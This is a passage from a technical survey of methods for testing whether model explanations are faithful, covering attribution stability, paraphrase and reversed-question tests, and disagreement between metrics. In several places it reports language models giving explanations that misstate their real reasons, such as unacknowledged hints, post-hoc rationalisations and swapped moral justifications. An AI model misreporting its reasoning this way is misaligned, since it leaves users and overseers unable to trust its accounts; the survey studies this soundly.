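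*Would this change your answer?* chose its edits to isolate causes. It started from unexpected behaviour in real conversations, and an investigating model ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. An explanation that blamed careless arithmetic would have sounded reasonable but given no reason to expect the new names to help.

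The study also gave an observer three tools that translate or label a model's internal activations, but none improved its predictions beyond what it could infer from the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour. However, the output of one tool, which the study examined in detail, explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A prose explanation can state that link, but experiments are still needed to test whether it is true.

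Even a well-chosen set of edits shows only what the model does, which is why *Would this change your answer?* defines explanations as claims about behaviour. This is enough for a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision, but not for a developer who wants to know which internal process to repair. Anyone who can run the model could answer the applicant's question directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, so the test is mainly useful for finding out how far to trust explanations when nobody can run the experiment.

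### Errors behind a good average

An average gain is the difference between the errors that explanations correct and the errors they cause. Suppose observers make 280 errors in 1,000 predictions without explanations and 180 with them, for an NSG of 36%. The explanations may have corrected 100 errors and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 50. An evaluator should report the number of errors corrected and the number caused separately.

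Averages over datasets can hide failures too. The mean NSG was 43% for diabetes records but only 6% for Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. Observers predicted its moral choices less accurately with its explanations than without them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, since some of these cases may have been so hard that the observers would have been wrong without the explanation too. But others were clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus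 4.5 did much the same.

In the income data, these errors were 1.6 times as common when the two cases differed in education, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age, where one might expect a model to hide its reasons. That is reassuring about systematic concealment, though not about individual decisions. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status in its explanation, yet its prediction changed when both were changed. An auditor concerned about race would need pairs of cases that differ only in race, and would have to examine the failures one by one. The models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons in any of these tasks, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would be as informative if they had one.

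## Checking stability under small changes

Infidelity concerns changes to the input that are large enough to matter. Evaluators also make changes that should not matter, such as adding faint noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym. If the model still makes the same decision in the same way, its explanation should stay about the same.

### Max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with a measure of stability called max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in an attribution when the input moves by no more than a radius r:

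SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(f, x) is again the list of scores, and the double bars measure distance.

Suppose a model rates an applicant by the higher of two exam marks, which are 0.52 and 0.50. The gradient is (1, 0), because tiny changes affect the rating only through the first mark. If the marks were swapped, the rating would be the same but the gradient would be (0, 1). These two inputs are about 0.03 apart, so with r = 0.05 the max-sensitivity is the distance between the two gradients, about 1.41. With r = 0.01, no input within the radius reverses the order of the marks, so the max-sensitivity is zero.

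Nobody can check every input within the radius, so evaluators try random ones and take the largest change they find. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, still estimates max-sensitivity this way. The estimate can only be too low, since a deliberate search might find a worse input.

### Smoothing

An attribution that scores every feature zero on every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible, but contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues therefore looked for ways to lower max-sensitivity that also lowered infidelity. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, can lower both.

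The table compares three attributions for the applicant with marks of 0.52 and 0.50. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the radius is 0.05, and the infidelity is computed by raising or lowering one mark at a time by 0.1.

| Attribution | Scores | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.0032 |
| Smoothed gradient | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.28 | 0.0016 |
| All zeros | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0042 |

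According to the gradient, lowering the first mark by 0.1 would lower the applicant's result by 0.1. The actual drop is 0.02, because the second mark is then higher and determines the result. The smoothed scores also reflect nearby inputs where the second mark is higher, so their predictions are closer on average.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed attribution at an input is never higher than the original attribution's average max-sensitivity around that input. Smoothing also lowers infidelity under certain conditions, mainly when the attribution varies much more from point to point than the model does and the attribution's errors partly cancel out. On handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The benefit was smaller for gradients multiplied by the input on small colour photographs,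 where max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and infidelity fell only from 15.99 to 13.94.

Too much smoothing makes an attribution worse. If the marks are 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient of (1, 0) correctly predicts the effect of any change of 0.1. With a noise level of 2, the smoothed scores are (0.61, 0.39), which wrongly attribute influence to the second mark. With even more noise, the scores approach (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant, which is another constant explanation.

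Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied this trade-off with networks trained on separate parts of the same image collection. More smoothing made the networks' maps more alike but less like the original gradient maps. Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the original map, while Yeh and colleagues measured closeness to the model's behaviour, so the two results are compatible. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding out why a model made a mistake, and more for discovering general patterns in the data.

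Developers can also train the model to be less sensitive to small changes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that training on deliberately perturbed images made saliency maps more stable against changes in the input, but less stable relative to changes in the output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps reduced this side effect.

### Fragile explanations or fragile models

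*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could produce a very different heat map without changing the predicted label. Many readers took this as evidence against the attribution methods. The paper cautions against that conclusion, because a gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one point, and the network itself may be that fragile. The gradient in the exam example reversed for a good reason, since a different mark now determined the rating.

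Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether small changes to a text can also change how a model decides. They built a two-stage classifier for sentences from film reviews. The first stage selected about 20% of the words, and the second stage rated the sentence from those words alone. This showed which evidence the model had used without the need for an attribution method. They then searched for synonyms that would change which words were selected but not the rating.

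When Ju and colleagues could replace 10% of the words, they found a version with an entirely different selection for 31.8% of the sentences, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they could replace 20%, they found one for 50.5%. A faithful attribution would have changed completely in these cases, and a stability test would have marked it as unreliable. The researchers searched for the worst case, and 20% of a short sentence is only a few words, so ordinary rewording would probably change the whole selection less often. But the experiment shows that the prediction assumption is weak when a matching label is the only evidence of similar decisions. With two possible labels, even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time.

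### What has to change for prose

Max-sensitivity needs a distance between inputs and a distance between explanations, and it assumes that the same input always produces the same explanation. None of this carries over directly to self-explanations.

A small change to a text has to be one that preserves its meaning, because there is no numeric radius around a sentence within which every change is small. Changing "thin" to "lean" in the film review alters only one word but turns a complaint into something close to praise, while rewriting it as "The story is slight, but the performances are excellent" alters most of the words and keeps the meaning. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses three meaning-preserving changes: replacing a word with a close synonym, reordering clauses, and translating the text into French and back.

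The result depends heavily on the type of change. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports that explanations for generative language models flipped in about 2% of cases after synonym replacement or back-translation, but in 20% after word deletion and 22% after shuffling. For encoders, which read text but do not generate it, explanations flipped in 83% of cases after deletion and 69% after shuffling. Deletion and shuffling can remove or alter the evidence, so many of those flips may have been correct.

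Comparing two explanations is harder still. "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot" and "The complaint about the plot outweighs the praise for the acting" contain the same words but give opposite reasons. A score for overall similarity would probably rate them as nearly identical. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, instead matched individual reasoning steps, using a model that judges whether one statement entails another:

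agreement = (matched steps in A + matched steps in B) / (all steps in A and B)

If explanation A has three steps, B has two, and both of B's steps match steps in A, the agreement is (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8.

The tool that compares the reasons also needs testing. *AnomalyJev* (2026) extracts claims from explanations of defects in images, and the researchers checked it on 150 explanations. It was right for 92.7% of paraphrases, where the claims should have stayed the same, for every rewrite that named a different type of defect, and for 93.9% of those that gave a different location. A version without the extra training examples extracted a type of defect from every explanation that had not named one. An evaluator using that version would have found changes in reasons that the model never gave.

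The same prompt can produce different explanations on different runs. *DecisionRobust* (2026) measures this variation by submitting each request eight times unchanged, and tests four paraphrases separately. Identical requests sometimes led to different decisions, though less often than deliberate attacks did. An evaluator who compares one explanation from the original prompt with one from a paraphrase cannot tell whether a difference comes from the rewording or from this variation between runs.

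### A procedure for self-explanations

The following procedure separates these sources of variation. It rewords the input, unlike Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test, which reworded the model's reasoning.

1. Submit the original prompt many times, and record the decision and the main reasons each time.
2. Write several paraphrases of the input without looking at the model's answers, and discard any that change the meaning.
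3. Submit each paraphrase as many times as the original.
4. Record whether the decision changed and, if the model's probabilities are available, how far they moved.
5. Match the reasons by meaning, and compare the differences between prompts with the differences among samples of the same prompt.

Suppose the model rates the film review as positive in all 20 samples, citing the acting in 16 and the position of the praise after "but" in 4. For a paraphrase, it also answers "positive" every time but cites the acting in 7 samples and the position in 13. If we drew one explanation from each prompt, the two would give different reasons 59% of the time. But two explanations drawn from the original prompt would also differ about 32% of the time, so sampling accounts for more than half of the apparent instability.

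Tanneru and colleagues used five samples of each original question and ten paraphrases. They found that more consistent explanations tended to be more faithful, but they compared averages for only five datasets, and one of the five did not fit the pattern for chains of thought. Asking the models how confident they were in their explanations could not replace sampling, because their average stated confidence was 94%.

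### Four possible results

| | Reasons stable | Reasons changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stable | Fits a faithful explanation, but also a stock phrase | A fault if the decision process stayed the same |
| Decision changed | The reasons do not account for the change | Expected from any explanation written to fit its answer |

An explanation passes if both the decision and the reasons are stable, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour. A model that explained every positive rating with "The overall tone is favourable" would also pass. Stability is equally weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models chose genes from experimental data and gave nearly identical answers on every run, but some of those answers shared no genes with the statistical reference.

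The most suspicious result is when the decision stays the same but the reasons change. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied language models that checked whether personnel documents followed instructions, such as a 200-word limit. Repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or assertion that each one relied on, grouped those that matched, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. This share was over 90% for instructions about specific items in the text and between 35% and 83% for subjective instructions, such as those about tone. For instructions that required counting, it was as low as 19%.

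A document has only one word count, so at the lowest figure about four in five of the stated counts must have been wrong. It is less clear whether the reasons changed. A model that counted 155 words on one run and 156 on the next would have passed the document for the same reason both times, that it was under the limit, but Shergadwala's method puts the two runs in different groups.

A change in the stated reason is a fault only if the decision process stayed the same, and an evaluator needs separate evidence of that. A deletion test on both versions of the input can provide some. If deleting "superb" from the original has about the same effect as deleting "excellent" from the paraphrase, the model probably decided in the same way both times. Even then, the two explanations may give different reasons that are both true. Sampling more explanations can help to check for this, because both reasons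 should then appear for both prompts.

When the decision changes but the stated reasons do not, something else must have caused the change. An explanation that lists the good acting and the thin plot for both a positive and a negative rating may be true but incomplete, since the model may have given the two nearly equal weight. If it gives the acting as the decisive reason for both ratings, it is wrong at least once.

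If both change, the test shows that the model's decision is sensitive to wording but shows little about its explanations.

### Reversed questions

Paraphrasing a question should not change the answer, and reversing a comparison should turn a "yes" into a "no" without changing the reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions with reversed comparisons, such as which of two places is further south or which of two films came out later, and asked each question ten times.

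In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning in one chain of thought that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern hemisphere. By the same reasoning, it should have answered "yes" when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. But it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case on the grounds that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents.

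Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points. This lean also had to point to the wrong answer on the question the model did worse on. The share of pairs counted as unfaithful was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are now old. The lowest rates are hard to interpret because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. Sampling also had some effect, since about 76% of the flagged pairs for the eight models with the lowest rates still met the conditions when the researchers drew 100 answers per question.

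Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls. The model's reasoning would then differ between the two questions, and the chain of thought could be faithful to a faulty process. This could explain the pairs that were inconsistent only in their facts, such as those giving two release dates for one film. Such pairs made up 52% of the flagged pairs for the median model. It cannot explain the 18% where the model used the same facts but switched arguments, which are the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that many of the factual changes were rationalisations too, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards "yes" or "no" in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

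### Small changes to the model

An evaluator can also keep the input fixed and change the model slightly. A common example is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) compared six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with versions compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight. On average, the quality of the self-explanations fell by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence by 48 people fell by up to 8.5%.

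Some individual results were much worse. One test measured how often explanations reflected a bias planted in the prompt. On pairs of sentences, one 4-bit method reduced Qwen2.5-14B's score from 90.0% to 41.8%. A second test measured how closely the parts of the input that contributed to the answer matched those that contributed to the explanation, on which the same compressed model improved from 0.819 to 0.895. Llama 3 70B, compressed with a different 4-bit method, fell only from 87.0% to 83.4% on the first test but from 0.741 to 0.278 on the second.

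Wang and colleagues compared overall scores, which could stay the same even if the compressed model gave a different reason for every answer. To measure stability, an evaluator would have to compare the original and compressed models' reasons on each input where their answers agree.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, made that kind of comparison for attributions. They fine-tuned a language model 200 times on the same data, varying only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. They kept models that were equally accurate and texts that all these models classified the same way. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network, and correlated each model's scores with the other models' average scores.

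When two classes of sentences differed only in whether they contained the name "John" or "James", the scores were almost perfectly stable. When the second class had a random word in place of "James", the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7. The models could recognise these sentences only by the absence of "John", and an attribution cannot highlight a word that isn't there. On real texts, attributions were more stable for distinguishing mathematics from astrophysics abstracts than for distinguishing news from opinion, possibly because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

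Equally accurate models may reach the same answer in different ways, so the lower stability on news articles doesn't show that the attributions were wrong. Models have far fewer ways to solve the task with the two names, so it is a good starting point for the same experiment with self-explanations. Each model should say that it looked for "John" or "James" or, in the version with random words, that "John" was missing.

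## What to do when methods and tests disagree

An evaluator who runs several methods and tests on one model will usually get conflicting results. Two explanations of the same prediction may conflict, or the same explanation may pass one test and fail another. Conflicts between explanations are often easier to resolve, because the explanations imply different things about the model and the evaluator can check which are true. When tests conflict, the evaluator first has to decide what a faithful explanation should get right.

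### How often attribution methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable across methods, since LIME's are coefficients and SHAP's are shares of a total.

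Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures of agreement. Suppose two methods give these as the four most important words of the film review, ranked by the size of the score:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "superb" +0.50 | "superb" +0.45 |
| 2 | "but" +0.20 | "thin" −0.25 |
| 3 | "thin" −0.15 | "but" −0.10 |
| 4 | "acting" +0.05 | "plot" −0.04 |

Three of the four words are in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only "superb" has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. "Superb" and "thin" have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.50. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign, which only "superb" has, so it is 0.25. The other two measures apply to features that the user selects. For "superb", "thin" and "but", the methods agree on the order of two of the three pairs, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.67 and rank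 correlation is 0.50.

The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on records of criminal defendants, records of German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On the photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

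Some of these disagreements arise without error, because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure only sensitivity, while the other two methods also take each feature's value into account. In a model with the output 2a + b, where a is 1 and b is 5, the gradients are 2 and 1, so a ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 5, so b ranks first. The first ranking helps a reader choose which feature to raise by one unit, while the second explains what made up the total of 7.

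### How people choose between them

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of attributions for the defendant network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7.0%. A third of the time, they explained their choice by citing the method's theory or how recent it was. In 32% of cases they preferred the attribution that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data.

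None of these reasons involves checking the model, and intuition may be the worst of them because it favors attributions that look plausible. One participant noticed that gradients multiplied by the input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and suspected that the data were biased. If the network did depend on race, a user who chose the more sensible-looking attribution would discard the one that revealed this dependence.

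Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 respondents (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanation methods at work or did not know how to resolve them. Only two mentioned measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, so the percentage is imprecise.

### Conflicting reasons from one model

A single model can give self-explanations that disagree. It may give different reasons on different runs or in different formats. For example, models proposed edits to parts of a record that they had rated as unimportant. Krishna and colleagues' measures have rough equivalents in prose: whether two explanations cite the same evidence, whether they count it for or against the answer, and whether they call the same piece decisive.

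Many differences between explanations are harmless. For example, "The reviewer praises the acting" and "The praise comes last" can both be true. But two explanations conflict if, according to one, the praise would have produced a positive rating wherever it appeared and, according to the other, it did so only because it followed "but". An evaluator can find out which is wrong by reversing the order of the clauses and resubmitting the review. Two lists of attribution scores rarely conflict in a way that one extra query can settle.

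Taking the most common reason is a poor substitute for this check. A model that learned from human writing tends to give the reason most people would give, so a majority vote may only find the explanation that sounds most plausible. When researchers sampled many chains of thought from a model that had followed a professor's hint, only a minority acknowledged the hint, and those were the informative ones.

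### The reliability of saliency tests

Psychologists check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they trust its scores. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied the same check to tests of saliency maps. They used four attribution methods, an edge detector, and a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes.

One of their tests removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A second removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should have caused only a small fall if the map was good. A third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the fall in confidence with the pixel's score. The researchers ran each test twice, once replacing pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

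Changing the order of removal reversed the ranking of the methods. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, the best method was either SHAP or gradients multiplied by the input, depending on the replacement colour. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best and gradients multiplied by the input came last. The edge detector uses no information about the network. It did well because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over these removes little that the network needs.

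To measure consistency, Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a judge that ranked the attribution methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the judges and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The value of α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easier to rank than the real methods. The one-pixel test scored between 0.04 and 0.18.

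The averages over all 10,000 test images were very precise, so a test can rank methods clearly overall and still be a poor guide to the map for one image. Flaws in the tests may not fully explain the low α values. A method may really work better on frogs than on ships, and α counts that variation as disagreement.

Comparing two tests on the same maps is more direct. The correlation between the one-pixel test and the highest-first test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Two versions of the highest-first test that differed only in replacement colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and do not claim that every test is this unreliable in every setting. They recommend repeating the checks on one's own model and data. A reliable test can still be wrong, because a test that gave the same wrong ranking on every image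 would have an α of 1.

### Three tests with three different winners

Tests can disagree even without measurement error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a four-feature model that scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions of that score. To test sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only the two features that each attribution ranks highest, and to test comprehensiveness, the evaluator removes them.

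| Attribution | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A has zero infidelity because it exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, which gives A the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves that same score of 1, which gives C the best comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not strange. However, Shanklin and colleagues built the example to produce a conflict, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

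They trace the conflict to three choices, which they write in one formula:

faithfulness = A_{ω∼ν} [ℓ(ω)]

Here ν describes the comparisons to make, such as the input with the top features removed. The rule ℓ determines what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison ω, and therefore what the explanation claims. The function A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

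An attribution or a highlighted word can be interpreted as more than one claim. If a method highlights "superb", it could mean that the positive rating depends on the word, which the comprehensiveness metric tests, or that the word is enough to produce the rating, which the sufficiency metric tests. Because the two metrics test different claims, more accurate measurement cannot settle a disagreement between them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, which evaluators have to complete for each use.

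Their analysis covers attributions and selected features, and it is limited to tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes ROAR. Unlike highlighted words, a self-explanation can leave little doubt about which comparison would test it. For example, a model can write "Without 'superb', I would have rated this negative".

### The reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues use American credit law to show how a setting can justify some of these choices. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and official guidance requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of features, and names the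 factors with the largest shares.

A reference profile close to the approval line suits this setting, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should show where the applicant fell short. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure, which is a different standard from the one the applicant failed to meet, but their procedure also allows a profile closer to the approval line.

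The setting does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, and that two other factors act independently:

| Factor | Shapley value | Effect of correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
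| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. If the figure for existing credit was wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of those, but the notice would give them no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of a single correction does not always work either. A penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither any weight. The law does not require either ranking, since a lender need not explain how a factor affected the decision. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, but their method has narrowed the dispute from whether the notice is faithful to whether its reasons should be ranked by shared responsibility or by the effect of correcting each one.

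### Tests of written explanations

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) applies the main tests of prose explanations to the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Earlier studies had used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether their results conflicted. The table shows the percentage of explanations counted as faithful on pairs of sentences, for two versions of Llama 2 and the much older GPT-2.

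| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Hints | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Added mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

Four of the tests favour the original Llama 2 and two favour the chat version. The original model's scores range from 1% to 65%, which slightly overstates the conflict because the inserted-words test applies to post-hoc explanations and the others apply to chains of thought. The chain-of-thought scores alone still range from 1% to 58%. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits, so it gets 100% on tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful and 0% on tests that count a changed answer as faithful. Its scores therefore give no information about its explanations.

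Tests can also disagree by chance. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task, the results varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations on each run.

They argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because each compares some of a model's outputs with others. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use separate internal processes to answer and to explain, and training could make their outputs agree.

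This is a deeper dispute than the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues treat an explanation as accurate if its claim about the model's behaviour is true. Parcalabescu and Frank want it to match the process inside the model, which no number of behavioural tests could establish. They concede that it is unclear, even with access to the internals, how far the two processes could differ before an explanation stopped being faithful. Someone worried that a model is concealing how it decides has more reason to accept the stricter standard than someone who only wants to know what would change a decision.

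### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, tries to get closer to the model's internal process. It compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation, in four steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φ_j of each input token j for the answer, by masking different sets of tokens and recording the answer's probability.
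2. Convert the values into ratios, r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|, so that their overall size does not matter.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the ratios for each input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 if their proportions match and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

Suppose that only three words of the film review matter, with the following ratios for the answer and for two possible explanations:

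| Input word | Answer "positive" | "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot" | "The acting is superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "thin" | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "but" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CC-SHAP | | 0.47 | 0.94 |

The fuller explanation scores much lower. "Thin" makes the answer "positive" less likely but the word "complaint" more likely, so the two ratios have opposite signs. An explanation can therefore lose points for correctly reporting the evidence against its answer.

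CC-SHAP also ignores the explanation's meaning. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as an advantage, because nobody has to interpret the text. But a false explanation such as "The complaint about the plot outweighs the praise for the acting" draws on the same words as the true one and could get a similar score.

Other weaknesses come from SHAP itself. SHAP works by masking tokens, which can produce the same out-of-distribution inputs as a deletion test, although the researchers describe CC-SHAP as needing no edits to the input. There are also far too many possible sets of tokens to try them all, so for an input of 50 tokens, the method samples 101 sets out of more than a thousand trillion. Shapley values divide joint effects between features, as in the loan example, and the impossibility theorems show that the values alone do not determine how a model behaves when a feature changes, so two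 processes can have matching values and work differently.

CC-SHAP varied much less between runs than the other measures. That makes it more reliable in Tomsett and colleagues' sense, but doesn't show that it measures faithfulness.

### Two tests that disagree half the time

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) compares two newer tests on four models and six datasets. The first averages three scores: whether questions the model has drawn from the explanation can be answered from it, whether rewriting the explanation to support another answer changes the model's prediction, and whether the model detects missing information when key words are removed. The second changes the explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer, and the explanation passes if the model then gives that answer.

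The tests disagreed about 48.3% of explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 50.4% overall. The choice of cut-off can produce this much disagreement, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the tests agree only by chance. The first test gives a score from 0 to 1, which the researchers turned into a pass or fail by setting the cut-off at the 75th percentile for each dataset and model. Two tests could rank 100 explanations in exactly the same order and still disagree about 50 of them if one passed the best 25 and the other passed the best 75.

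The cut-off may not have worked as intended either. On GSM8K's maths problems, 158 of Mistral-7B's 250 explanations passed the first test and failed the second. So at least 63% reached a cut-off meant to select roughly the top quarter, presumably because many scores were tied.

The direction of the disagreements helps separate these effects. On GSM8K, an average of 119 explanations per model passed only the first test and 10 passed only the second, so the first test's greater leniency could explain most of the disagreements. On ECQA, the averages were 104 and 46. If the tests had differed only in leniency, no explanation would have passed only the second test, so they also ranked the ECQA explanations differently.

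The choice of test made a practical difference when Dhaini and colleagues used the explanations as worked examples in prompts. Mistral-7B solved 48.7% of the GSM8K problems with randomly chosen examples, 43.0% with the examples that the first test rated most faithful, and 8.2% with those that the second test rated most faithful. These figures measure how useful the examples were, not how faithful, but they show that a developer could not treat the two tests as interchangeable.

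### Averaging, choosing and reporting

Averaging is appropriate when the measurements estimate the same quantity, such as repeated samples of an explanation or deletion tests with different replacement colours. When tests check different claims, the average depends on which tests the evaluator includes. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, adding up each attribution's ranks on the three tests gives 5 for B, 6 for C and 7 for A, so B wins with the lowest total. If the evaluator added two more tests that ranked the attributions as comprehensiveness does, C would win. This could easily happen, because three of the eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote measure the effect of disturbing the features an explanation names. Parcalabescu and Frank averaged across tests to compare models, and advise caution about the result for this reason.

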